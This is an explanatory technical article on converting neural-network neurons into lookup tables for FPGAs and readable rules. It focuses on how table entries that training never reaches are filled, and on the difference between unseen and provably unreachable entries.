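# Lookup-table neurons and the entries that training never reaches

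## How a neuron becomes a lookup table

A lookup table lists a function's output for every possible input, so a machine can look up an answer instead of calculating it. Engineers can replace an artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, with such a table if the neuron's inputs take only a limited number of values. They do this mostly to build very fast circuits. A smaller group of researchers does it to turn a network into rules that people can read.

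The data used to train a network usually reach only some of the rows in these tables. Designers often let software fill in the remaining rows with whatever outputs make the circuit smaller or the rules shorter. This doesn't change how the network behaves on its training data, but when a new input reaches one of those rows, the network's behaviour depends on the output the software chose.

### From arithmetic to a table

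A conventional neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation. For example, a neuron might have four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 ("fire") if 2a + b + c − d is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. A neuron like this, whose activation is just a threshold, is called a McCulloch–Pitts neuron. Four inputs with two values each allow only 16 combinations, so we can work out every output in advance. In the table below, 0110 means that a is 0, b and c are 1, and d is 0.

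| abcd | 2a + b + c − d | Output | abcd | 2a + b + c − d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0001 | −1 | 0 | 1001 | 1 | 0 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 1010 | 3 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 1011 | 2 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1 | 0 | 1100 | 3 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 1101 | 2 | 1 |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 1110 | 4 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 0 | 1111 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry pairs an input combination with its output. The neuron fires on eight of the 16 entries. The table can then replace the weights and threshold, because it gives the same output as the neuron for every possible input.

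The same procedure works for far more complicated neurons. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method, which is to feed the neuron every possible combination of input bits and record each output. This works whatever the neuron computes internally, as long as its inputs and outputs are discrete. Designers of such networks therefore quantise the inputs and outputs, meaning that they round them to a few allowed levels, but the weights can keep their full precision. In one example from *LogicNets*, a neuron with six one-bit inputs has six weights and four further parameters for batch normalisation, a rescaling step that makes training easier. At 32 bits each, these parameters occupy 320 bits, while the equivalent table has 64 one-bit entries and takes a fifth of the space.

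The size of the table does not depend on how complex the neuron's function is, so designers have since made that function more complex. *PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) replaced the weighted sum with a polynomial, which lets a neuron respond to products of its inputs as well as to the inputs themselves. Later designs train a small network inside each neuron. The extra arithmetic is needed only during training and the one-off enumeration.

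What does determine the size is the number of input bits. Fan-in is the number of inputs a neuron reads. With a fan-in of F and b bits per input, the neuron receives bF bits in all, and its table has

2^(bF) entries.

A neuron with three 4-bit inputs or six 2-bit inputs has 12 input bits, so its table has 2^12 = 4,096 entries. *ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for compressing tables on networks that include both kinds of neuron. A table's storage is the number of entries times the number of output bits, so 4,096 entries with a 4-bit output take 16,384 bits. Adding a fourth 4-bit input would raise the count to 65,536 entries, and a neuron with 32 input bits would have more than four billion.

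### Tables on a chip

Lookup-table neurons are used mainly by people who program field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the user can set and reset after manufacture. It contains a grid of small logic blocks joined by configurable wiring. A typical block holds a tiny lookup table and a one-bit memory that stores the result until the next clock tick. An engineer can make the chip compute almost any digital function that fits on it by changing the contents of the tables and the wiring between them.

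The tables on the chip have a fixed size, commonly six input bits and one output bit, whereas the table of a neuron can be much larger. The literature accordingly distinguishes logical tables (L-LUTs) from physical ones (P-LUTs). In the definition that Cassidy, Andronic and Constantinides (2026), in *ExitLUT*, give, a logical table is a function at the level of the model, here the whole table of one neuron, and synthesis software later maps it onto the physical tables of the chip. A seven-input logical table, for instance, needs three physical ones. Two of them hold the two halves of the table, and the third uses the seventh input bit to select which half supplies the answer. Umuroglu and colleagues generalise this construction into an estimate of the number of six-input physical tables that a logical table with X input bits and Y output bits needs:

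(Y/3) × (2^(X−4) − (−1)^X).

The formula gives 340 physical tables for 12 input bits and 4 output bits. With 32 input bits and one output bit, the count rises to nearly 90 million, more than the largest FPGAs of 2020 could hold.

This constraint shaped LogicNets, the design from which most current work on the subject descends. Researchers at the FPGA maker Xilinx designed networks in which every neuron was small enough to tabulate, instead of converting existing networks, whose neurons may read hundreds of inputs. Each neuron reads only a handful of neurons in the previous layer, which the software picks at random before training, and the values passing between layers have at most a few bits. No neuron in the networks they tested had more than 15 input bits. They trained these networks with ordinary methods, computed each neuron's output for every possible input, wrote the tables as read-only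 memories in a hardware description language, and used synthesis software to fit them onto the chip. A simulation of the circuit gave the same results as the trained network.

Using lookup tables makes the network fast. A processor has to fetch weights from memory and multiply them, reusing the same arithmetic units many times. In a LogicNets circuit, every neuron has its own piece of the chip, and a new input can enter at every tick of the clock. Umuroglu and colleagues had two applications in mind. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, and the filters that decide what to keep must handle 40 million events per second and respond in under a microsecond. Network intrusion detection also needs speed, because a filter that cannot inspect packets as fast as they arrive slows the whole connection. On a CERN task, sorting jets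 of particles by their origin, the largest LogicNets design took 13 nanoseconds and reached 71.8% accuracy. An earlier FPGA network with conventional arithmetic had reached 75%, so the restriction on fan-in reduced accuracy, but the earlier network took 50 nanoseconds and used more than twice as many physical tables.

Later work needs far fewer tables. Sun, Que and colleagues (2026), in *HGQ-LUT*, report 73.7% on the jet task with 666 physical tables and 75.4% with 6,042, while LogicNets needed 37,931 for 71.8%. They give each logical table a single input of several bits and add up the outputs of many such tables. They still fill each table by running through all of its possible inputs.

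The finished circuits in LogicNets were on average 39 times smaller than the formula had predicted. This was partly because the synthesis software deleted neurons with no path to the output, and partly because trained neurons tend to produce tables with considerable regularity, which the software can exploit without changing any output. A table with 14 input bits and 2 output bits should need 682 physical tables in the worst case, but in one network such neurons used between 10 and 262 each. The methods in the rest of this subject go further by letting some outputs change.

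### Tables as rules

A table also completely describes what a neuron does, which has attracted researchers with no interest in chips. Each entry with output 1 can be written as a condition. For example, entry 0110 of the example neuron becomes "b and c hold, and a and d do not". Joining the conditions for all eight such entries with "or" gives a sentence that is true exactly when the neuron fires. Logicians call this "or" of "and"s disjunctive normal form (DNF).

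Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, build models on this principle for tables of data such as medical or credit records. Each neuron picks a few yes-or-no features, computes a weighted sum and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, as in the example above. After training, they enumerate the entries of every neuron and convert each table to DNF. They do this for accountability. They argue that in medicine, finance or public policy, an explanation constructed after the fact for an opaque model may not match how the model decides. They want explanations that are *global*, with one set of rules covering all inputs, and *exact*, with the rules reproducing the model's output instead of approximating it. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) had the same two aims for an earlier system, TT-rules, which they introduced in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, and gave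 safety-critical applications as the reason. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin disclose that all three of them are affiliated with a company that sells the TT-SPARSE method.

Length is the obstacle here, as area is on a chip. Written out entry by entry, the sentence for the example neuron contains eight clauses of four conditions each, or 32 conditions for one small neuron. Soegeng and colleagues measure complexity by counting conditions across the whole model, and they cite experiments suggesting that people can no longer make practical sense of a rule set once its complexity passes about 50. One of their models, which estimates the probability of heart disease, has a complexity of 15. To get rules that short, they use a logic minimiser, a program that searches for the shortest expression compatible with a table, and they give it some freedom over what the table contains.

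### Entries that the designer leaves free

Researchers in this field first used that freedom out of necessity. In *NullaNet*, two years before LogicNets, Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) wanted to run networks without fetching weights from memory, because a fetch from main memory takes hundreds of times as much energy per bit as a multiplication. They too described enumerating a neuron's possible inputs, but saw that this would fail for the networks they had in mind. In one of these, each layer had 100 neurons with one-bit outputs, and every neuron in the next layer read all 100, so its table would have 2^100 entries, about 10^30. The training set had at most 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so it could reach at most 60,000 of those entries.

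Nazemi and colleagues therefore recorded outputs only for the input combinations that arose when they ran the training data through the network. They took over the vocabulary of circuit design for the result:

- The **ON-set** contains the entries whose output must be 1.
- The **OFF-set** contains the entries whose output must be 0.
- The **don't-cares** are all the other entries, and the minimiser may give each of them either value.

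The ON-set and the OFF-set together form the care set, the entries whose outputs the designer must keep. A free entry's fill is the value it finally receives.

A table of 4,096 entries, or of 16, is small enough to compute in full, and both ReducedLUT and TT-SPARSE compute the trained neuron's output for every entry. They then discard the outputs for entries that the training data never reached, because leaving those entries free allows a smaller circuit or a shorter rule. Umuroglu and colleagues called the NullaNet approach lossy for this reason and their own lossless. Guo (2025) notes in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* that the simplified circuit is not guaranteed to agree with the original network on inputs that training did not supply.

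Suppose the example neuron sits in the second layer of a network, and its inputs a, b, c and d are the outputs of four first-layer neurons. An engineer runs the whole training set through the trained network and records which combinations of these inputs occur. Only six of the 16 do: 0000, 0001 and 0100, for which the neuron outputs 0, and 1010, 1011 and 1110, for which it outputs 1. The other ten entries are unseen. The engineer can't tell from this record whether any of them is also *unreachable*, meaning that no input to the network could ever produce it.

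As long as the engineer keeps the full table, all 16 entries belong to the care set, with eight in the ON-set and eight in the OFF-set. If the engineer declares the unseen entries free, the sets shrink:

| Set | Entries |
|---|---|
| ON-set | 1010, 1011, 1110 |
| OFF-set | 0000, 0001, 0100 |
| Don't-cares | 0010, 0011, 0101, 0110, 0111, 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101, 1111 |

The original neuron outputs 1 on five of the ten don't-cares (0110, 1000, 1100, 1101 and 1111) and 0 on the other five, but a minimiser that receives only the three sets has no access to these outputs. Because each of the ten entries can be 0 or 1, 2^10 = 1,024 complete tables match the training data, and the original neuron's table is one of them.

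## Which entries are unseen, and which can never be reached

To find the unseen entries, an engineer freezes the trained network, runs every training example through it once, and marks the entry that each example looks up in each neuron's table. Any entry left unmarked is unseen. One of the networks that Cassidy and colleagues compressed with ReducedLUT recognises handwritten digits with 566 tables. Its training set has 60,000 images, so the pass involves about 34 million look-ups, which is little work for a computer.

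The ticks guarantee that software can later change any number of unseen entries, in any number of neurons, without changing the network's answers on the training data. On a training example, every first-layer neuron still looks up a seen entry and gives the same output as before. The second layer therefore receives the same combinations as before and also looks up seen entries, and the same holds for each later layer.

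Some engineers give up part of this guarantee to get a smaller circuit. Cassidy and colleagues describe earlier work that also freed entries reached very rarely in the training data, and suggest extending their own method the same way. If an engineer frees an entry that only two of 60,000 images reach, the network's output for those two images may change.

The ticks don't show why an entry is missing. Perhaps the training set was too small to reach it, or perhaps no possible input could reach it.

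### Too few examples, or examples too much alike

Each table in the NullaNet network has 2^100 entries, and that size alone explains why almost all of them are unseen. Even if each of the 60,000 training images produced a different input combination, they would reach fewer than five in every 10^26 entries.

The tables in ReducedLUT are far smaller, and the same explanation fails for them. Suppose that all 2^n combinations of a neuron's inputs were equally likely and that the examples were independent. After N examples, the expected number of unseen entries would be

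2^n × (1 − 2^(−n))^N.

The table below applies this formula to the networks that Cassidy and colleagues compressed. The jet networks sort particle jets by their origin, a task from CERN.

| Tables | Entries per table | Training examples | Examples per entry | Expected unseen entries per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 4,096 | 60,000 | 15 | 0.002 |
| Jet networks, most layers | 4,096 | 800,000 | 195 | about 10^(−81) |
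| Larger jet network, first layer | 16,384 | 800,000 | 49 | about 10^(−17) |

If all combinations were equally likely, the training data would reach practically every entry. So any entries missing from these tables must be missing because some combinations are much rarer than others.

Entries can go unseen because a neuron's inputs are constant or correlated. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the corners are black in every example. A neuron that read six corner pixels would look up the same entry for all 60,000 training images and never reach the other 4,095. In deeper layers, neurons often respond to overlapping parts of the input, so their outputs are correlated and many combinations of them hardly ever occur.

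In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted two language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT, into logic circuits that classify tweets by emotion. They argue that a small circuit can replace a large network because real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible values, and the circuit has to match the network only there.

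The size of the effect is hard to judge because Cassidy and colleagues don't report what share of entries they found to be unseen. The sizes in the table above aren't enough to calculate that share, because it depends on how strongly each neuron's inputs are correlated.

### Entries that no input can reach

The example neuron from the previous section illustrates the difference between an entry that training happened to miss and one that no input can reach. Its inputs a, b, c and d come from four first-layer neurons, and the training data reached only six of its 16 entries. Suppose the network has four one-bit inputs, x, y, z and w. Neuron a fires if x and y are both 1, and neuron c fires if at least one of them is 1. Neuron b copies z, and neuron d copies w.

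If a fires, then x and y are both 1, so c must fire as well. No input can make a equal 1 while c equals 0, so four of the ten unseen entries can never be reached. The other six are unseen because of the training data, in which x always equalled y, and z and w were never both 1.

| Entries (abcd) | In the training data | Can any input reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0001, 0100, 1010, 1011, 1110 | Seen | Yes |
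| 0010, 0011, 0110, 0111 | Unseen | Yes, when x and y differ |
| 0101, 1111 | Unseen | Yes, when z and w are both 1 |
| 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101 | Unseen | No |

Circuit designers call an unreachable entry a *satisfiability don't-care*. Lee, Riener and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution*, illustrate the term with the same pair of functions, an "and" and an "or" that share their inputs. The formal definition, which Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2023) give in *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis*, is that no assignment of values to the network's inputs ever produces the combination. Write h(u) for the combination that arrives at the neuron when the network's input is u. Then, for an entry v:

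- v is **unseen** if h(u) ≠ v for every u in the training set;
- v is **unreachable** if h(u) ≠ v for every u that the network can accept.

An entry is unseen if no training example reaches it, and unreachable if no possible input does. The next example may reach an unseen entry, unless that entry is also unreachable. More data can shorten the list of unseen entries, but can't show that a remaining entry is unreachable unless the data include every possible input. Covering every input is feasible for the example network, which has only 16, but not for images of 784 pixels with four grey levels each, because there are about 10^472 of them.

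First-layer tables often have no unreachable entries, however many are unseen. A neuron that reads six different pixels can receive any combination of their values, because someone could draw an image with those values. Of the digit network's 566 tables, 256 are in the first layer.

### Proof by solver

For deeper layers, designers use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. To check whether a can be 1 while c is 0, the engineer gives the solver the formula "x and y, and not (x or y)". The solver proves that no values satisfy it, so the four entries are unreachable. If the engineer instead checks whether a can be 0 while c is 1, the solver returns an answer such as x = 1, y = 0. The engineer can run this input through the network and see that it reaches an unseen entry.

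Designers also run sample inputs through their circuits, much as an engineer runs the training set through a network, but they don't treat the results as proof that a change is safe. In the method of Lee, Riener and colleagues (2020), simulation with a limited set of inputs quickly rules out most of the changes that would alter the circuit's behaviour. For each remaining change, the solver looks for an input on which the old and new circuits disagree. If it finds one, the software rejects the change and adds the input to the set, so that later simulations will catch similar errors. If it proves that no such input exists, the change is safe.

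Simulation alone isn't enough, because it can easily miss rare values. An "and" gate with 20 independent inputs outputs 1 for only about one in a million random patterns, so a designer who tried a few thousand could conclude that its output was always 0. Lee and colleagues therefore use the solver to look for an input that produces the missing value, and replace the gate with a constant only if the solver proves that no such input exists.

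NullaNet and ReducedLUT stop after the simulation. They don't guarantee that the new circuit will agree with the old one on every input, so they don't need the proof.

### Entries whose output makes no difference

An entry can also be free because later neurons keep its output from affecting the network's answer. Suppose that the example neuron feeds only one third-layer neuron, which fires only if the example neuron and a neighbour, g, both fire. Suppose too that g fires if b or c is 1. When b and c are both 0, neither g nor the third-layer neuron fires, whatever the example neuron outputs. A designer could switch the outputs of entries 0000 and 0001 from 0 to 1 without changing the network's answer on any input.

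Designers call these entries *observability don't-cares*. Training data reached both of them, so the ticking procedure would have kept their outputs fixed. Even when examples reach an entry thousands of times, it can be provable that changing its output never affects the network's output. An entry that no example has reached may still determine the network's answer to a new input.

Mishchenko and Brayton (2005), in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, describe how to find both kinds of provably free entry together:

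1. Take two copies of the network and give them the same inputs. In the second copy, invert the output of the neuron in question.
2. Compare the final outputs of the two copies. If they differ, the neuron's output matters for that input.
3. Simulate random inputs and note the neuron's input combination whenever the outputs differ. Each of these combinations belongs to the care set.
4. Ask the SAT solver for an input that makes the outputs differ and produces a combination not yet on the list. Add what it finds, and repeat until it proves that no such input remains.

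Every entry still not on the list is a don't-care, meaning that either no input reaches it or its value never affects the network's output when one does. Mishchenko and Brayton found that random simulation often finds the whole care set, so the solver only has to prove that no entries are missing.

A network made entirely of lookup tables is already a logic circuit, so in principle this method applies to it directly. NullaNet is harder because its first layer uses ordinary arithmetic, which the engineer would also have to translate into logic. Large tables are another obstacle, because the solver lists care entries one at a time. Mishchenko and Brayton recommend the method for neurons with roughly ten input bits or fewer, and the tables in ReducedLUT have 12 or 14. For large networks, Mishchenko and Brayton examine only a few layers around each neuron, which misses some don't-cares but never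 reports a false one. They include in this window any paths that branch and then meet again, since such paths are a main cause of don't-cares. In the example network, x and y both feed a and c, whose outputs meet in the example neuron.

A proof of this kind holds only for the network as it was when the solver examined it. In the training data x always equals y, so the tables of neurons a and c each have two unseen entries, the ones where x and y differ. If a minimiser may fill them freely, it can reduce a to a copy of x and c to a copy of y. All training examples still give the same results, but the input x = 1, y = 0 now produces a = 1 and c = 0, the combination that the solver had proved impossible. Observability don't-cares raise a similar problem, because one neuron's output may be hidden only as long as another neuron keeps its table. Mishchenko and Brayton therefore compute one neuron's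 don't-cares and change that neuron before computing those of the next. However, an engineer can change all the unseen entries at the same time without affecting any training example.

### Don't-cares and don't-knows

Some combinations are impossible for reasons outside the network. For example, software often encodes a choice among three options as three bits, exactly one of which is 1. Only three of the eight combinations ever occur, but the network's tables don't show this, so a solver given only the network would treat all eight as possible. Lee and colleagues call these impossible combinations *external don't-cares* and point out that someone has to supply them from knowledge of the surrounding system.

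*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* uses external don't-cares to shorten rules. Some follow automatically from this kind of encoding. Others come from background knowledge, and one illustration relies on common sense about people's birthplace, education and marital status. The don't-cares that follow from the encoding are safer, because they hold as long as the encoding software works correctly, while common sense about people may have exceptions.

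Treating unseen entries as free adds another external assumption, that future inputs will produce only the combinations that the training data produced. Miyasaka, Zhang and colleagues note in *Logic Synthesis for Generalization and Learning Addition* that learning from examples resembles circuit design with external don't-cares, except that the goal of learning is to generalise from the examples. People train a network so that they can use it on new inputs, whereas nobody tests an ordinary circuit on the combinations that its designer has ruled out.

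Costamagna and De Micheli (2023), in *Accuracy recovery*, use a notation that distinguishes the two cases. In a standard specification, each entry holds 0, 1 or *, where * is a don't-care. They add a fourth symbol, ?, for a *don't-know*, an entry whose right output exists but isn't in the specification. The training set supplies the zeros and ones, and the test set is a sample of the question marks. Costamagna and De Micheli judge a circuit by how many of the sampled entries it gets right, as well as by its size.

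With the entries in order from 0000 to 1111, and leaving aside the neurons that hide outputs, the example neuron's table in this notation is

`00??0???**11**1?`

An engineer who treats every unseen entry as free works instead from

`00**0*****11**1*`

The four stars in the first version can be filled in 2^4 = 16 ways, and the completed tables all give the same results on every possible input. The ten stars in the second can be filled in 1,024 ways, and those tables all give the same results only on the training data.

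Many papers use "don't-care" for both symbols. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses it for every entry missing from a partial table. But the paper aims to predict those entries correctly, and it measures error over the whole table, weighting every entry equally. All of its missing entries are therefore don't-knows in Costamagna and De Micheli's terms.

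Other descriptions are more misleading. Li and colleagues define every combination that is absent from a sample as a "satisfiability don't-care", although the term normally implies a proof that the combination cannot occur. When they converted DistilGPT2, they used only the 3,032 training tweets that the model classified correctly and left out the other 225. A combination that occurs only in those 225 tweets counts as a satisfiability don't-care under their definition, even though a real tweet produces it. Their method does rely on true unreachability in its small code tables, where it frees only the bit patterns that stand for no code. Guo describes the don't-cares of ReducedLUT as input values "that do not affect the output". That would fit observability don't-cares, but ReducedLUT selects its entries only by their absence from the training data. A reader who took either description literally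 would expect the simplified circuit to match the original on all inputs, which neither method establishes.

### How often new inputs land on unseen entries

The share of a table's entries that are unseen is a poor predictor of how often new inputs will reach them. For example, the neuron that reads six corner pixels has 4,095 unseen entries out of 4,096, but ordinary images of digits will almost never reach any of them.

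A better guide is the number of entries that exactly one training example reached. If N₁ is this number for a given table and N is the number of training examples, the chance that the next similar input lands on an unseen entry of that table is approximately

N₁ / N.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. It works because a training example, if removed from the set and treated as new, lands on an unseen entry exactly when no other example reached that entry. This is true of N₁ of the N training examples. If p(v) is the probability that an input reaches entry v, the expected value of N₁/N is the sum of p(v) × (1 − p(v))^(N−1) over all entries. Each term is the probability that N − 1 examples miss the entry and the next one hits it.

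Suppose that in one table of the digit network, 120 entries have exactly one visitor each among the 60,000 training images. The estimate is 120/60,000, or 0.2%, so about 20 of 10,000 new images would land on an unseen entry of this table. A network has many tables, however. If all 566 had the same rate and behaved independently, the chance that an image hit at least one unseen entry somewhere would be

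1 − 0.998^566 ≈ 68%.

Independence is unrealistic because neurons share inputs, and an oddly drawn digit is likely to produce unusual combinations in many tables at once. The rate for a single table is compatible with any share of affected images from 0.2%, if the same images caused all the hits, to 100%, if the hits were spread as widely as possible.

An engineer can avoid the assumption by counting images instead of entries. Some training images are the only ones to reach a particular entry in some table, and the number of such images divided by 60,000 estimates the rate for the whole network. The network was fitted to these images, however, and may respond differently to new ones. An engineer can check the estimate by running held-out images, such as the 10,000 that Nazemi and colleagues kept for validation, through the finished network and counting how many reach unseen entries.

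The estimate could be much higher for tables as wide as those in NullaNet. With 100 input bits, many images may produce a combination that no other image shares. If 45,000 of the 60,000 images did so in some layer, the estimate for that layer would be 75%, and the minimiser's choices would affect most new images. At 0.2%, they would affect few in any one table.

All of these figures assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. An attacker trying to evade a network intrusion filter has good reason to send unusual inputs. Equipment can also change. Suppose that x and y in the example network are two sensors that measure the same thing, and that the training set reached each of the six seen entries thousands of times. No entry was reached exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If sensor y then fails and always reports 0, every input with x = 1 makes a equal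 0 and c equal 1, and so reaches an unseen entry. People may not notice unless the circuit checks for unseen entries while it runs. The four entries with a = 1 and c = 0 remain unreachable unless someone changes neurons a and c, because the solver's proof also covers inputs from a broken sensor.

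## What an unseen entry holds before any minimisation

When a new input reaches an unseen entry, the table returns whatever value the entry holds. That value may follow from the neuron's weights, be left over from before training began, or come from a default or a coin toss. Papers often call it arbitrary regardless of its origin. A minimiser that treats the entry as free discards the value, and how much that matters depends on where the value came from.

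### Values that follow from the weights

In LogicNets, ReducedLUT and TT-SPARSE, software computes every table entry from a trained neuron, so an unseen entry holds the neuron's output for an input that never occurred in training. For the example neuron, 1,024 tables fit the training data, and the weights (2, 1, 1 and −1) and threshold (2) determine which one is used.

A weighted sum rules out most tables before any data arrive. With four input bits, a threshold neuron can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible tables. Neurons with a polynomial or a small network inside can produce more, so their form constrains the unseen entries less.

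But the training data don't fully determine the weights. In the example, a and c are equal in every training example, so only the total of their two weights affects the sums. A neuron with weight 1 on a and weight 2 on c would compute exactly the same sums on all the training data. The two neurons can differ only where a and c differ:

| abcd | Can any input reach it? | Output with 2a + b + c − d | Output with a + b + 2c − d |
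|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | No | 1 | 0 |

They disagree on four entries, and new inputs can reach two of these, 0010 and 0111.

Nothing in gradient descent, the usual training method, favours one of the two neurons over the other. At each step it changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If a and c agree on every example, their weights receive identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument for an input that never changes during training. That input's weight moves in step with the bias, the constant added to the neuron's sum.

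So the output at 0010 may come from a random number drawn before the network saw any data. In real training, neurons a and c are also learning, and may have given different outputs early on. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would shrink the difference too.

### Entries that are trained directly

In a *weightless* network, training adjusts the table entries directly, so there are no weights to extrapolate from. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version, the differentiable weightless network, in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, a study of how well such networks survive memory faults. Each table reads a few bits that the software picks pseudo-randomly from the previous layer, and the last layer counts the votes for each class. A lookup has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training estimates how flipping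 an entry would change the network's error and adjusts the entry accordingly.

Each weight in a neuron affects many entries. Raising the weight on b in the example neuron raises the sum for all eight entries in which b is 1. The entries in a lookup table are independent, so, as Bacellar and colleagues point out, a fault affects only the inputs that address the damaged part. This independence also limits what a table can learn about one entry from examples of others. If a training method adjusts only the entry that an example looks up, an entry that no example looks up keeps its initial value, even if that value was chosen at random.

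Examples may have reached an entry during training even if it is unseen in the finished network. As the tables in earlier layers change, examples stop producing some combinations and start producing others. An entry reached only in the first few passes may hold a value that suited an earlier version of the network.

Other training methods do spread what they learn to neighbouring entries. Suppose that during training the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and that the table returns an average of all its entries, weighted by how closely each one matches the inputs. With two inputs at 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are as follows:

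- entry 11: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- entry 10: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- entry 01: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- entry 00: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

An update based on this example mostly changes entry 11, but it also pushes the other three in the same direction. An entry that no example reaches once the inputs are rounded to 0 or 1 would then tend to resemble its neighbours. Differentiable logic gate networks link entries differently, because training selects a whole two-input gate, such as "and" or "exclusive or", and so sets all four entries of the gate's table together.

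### Counts, defaults and coin tosses

The simplest way to fill a lookup table is to count training examples. Costamagna and De Micheli describe a method by Chatterjee, who wanted to know whether a network that only memorises its training data could still do well on new data. His networks consist of lookup tables with randomly chosen inputs. For each entry, the method counts how many of the training examples that reach it have label 0 and how many have label 1. It stores the more common label and breaks ties at random. An unseen entry has a count of zero for both labels, so its value is chosen at random. Two networks with the same training data and wiring but different random tie-breaks would disagree on about half of the unseen entries in their first layer.

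Counting can also give odd values to entries that many examples reach. Suppose the right answer is 1 only when four inputs are all 1, and a table reads two of them. Even when both are 1, the other two are also 1 in only a quarter of cases, so the majority answer is 0. Every entry in the table becomes 0, so the table carries no information. Costamagna and De Micheli avoid this in their own method by listing the two-input functions compatible with the clear-cut entries, dropping the trivial ones and ranking the rest by how well they match the right answers.

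Older weightless networks, which Igor Aleksander and his colleagues developed from the 1980s, were explicitly designed to deal with unseen entries. Their image recogniser WiSARD has a separate set of tables for each class. All entries start at 0, and each training image writes a 1 into the entries it reaches in the tables for its own class. To classify a new image, WiSARD counts how many tables in each set return 1. A 0 means that no training image of that class reached the entry, and isn't a guess about the right output.

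The *probabilistic logic node*, a later design, can store a third value, "undefined", besides 0 and 1. A node that looks up an undefined entry outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the entry stays marked as undefined until training replaces it. Chatterjee's method makes the same random choice but stores the result, so the entry then looks the same as one set by training.

The *generalising RAM* adds a step after training that spreads each stored output to nearby undefined entries. Distance is the number of input bits that differ. If an entry is equally close to a stored 0 and a stored 1, it stays undefined.

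In the example neuron's table, this procedure would fill only two of the ten unseen entries. Entry 0101 is one bit away from 0001 and 0100, which both hold 0, so it becomes 0. Entry 1111 is one bit away from 1011 and 1110, so it becomes 1. The other eight, which are exactly the entries where a and c differ, are tied. The training data doesn't distinguish between the two threshold neurons on these entries, but the weighted sums still give each one a definite output.

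Filling an unseen entry from its neighbours works only if neighbouring entries tend to have the same output. *Parity*, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is the extreme counterexample. Changing any single bit changes the output, so an unseen entry that takes its value from a seen entry one bit away is always wrong.

### The low-degree pattern

Networks trained by gradient descent can often fit the data in far more ways than a single threshold neuron can, but training favours some of these fits over others. Abbe and colleagues studied which ones, writing each bit as +1 or −1 so that any function of the bits is a sum of products of inputs. The *degree* of a term is the number of different inputs multiplied together in it. They found that several kinds of network tend towards the *min-degree interpolator*, the function that matches every seen entry while relying as little as possible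 on high-degree terms.

Their smallest example has two relevant inputs, p and q. The right output is the product pq, which is +1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. The combination p = q = −1 never occurs in training. At least one input is therefore always +1, so on the training data

(1 − p)(1 − q) = 0, and therefore pq = p + q − 1.

The right-hand side has degree 1 instead of 2, and the training data can't distinguish it from the product:

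| p | q | In training? | pq | p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +1 | −3 |

If +1 means true and we round −3 to −1, the nearest allowed output, then a network that follows the low-degree pattern has learned "p and q" instead of "p equals q".

Abbe and colleagues hid these two inputs among 13 irrelevant ones and trained on all 24,576 combinations that avoid p = q = −1. They repeated each experiment ten times. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, ended up very close to p + q − 1. So did a random features model, in which training adjusts only the last layer. An ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a blend of the two solutions:

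(1 − α)(p + q − 1) + α pq.

At the unseen combination this equals −3 + 4α, which is positive only if α is above 3/4. Larger learning rates (the size of the training steps) increased α in the ordinary network, but α never reached 0.5, so after rounding the unseen entry would have been wrong every time.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the preference arises in the random features model as the numbers of inputs and features grow. High-degree products make up only a small part of randomly chosen features, so the model needs large weights to reproduce one. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it avoids high-degree terms whenever lower-degree ones fit the data. The proof requires a suitable activation function, and the preference is weaker with ReLU, one of the most common.

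In another of their examples, three voters decide by majority, and the first two never both vote no in training. In the missing cases, the min-degree interpolator follows the third voter, which is right if that voter also votes no and wrong otherwise. A person might have guessed the majority rule because it treats all three voters alike, but none of the four kinds of network they tried recovered it.

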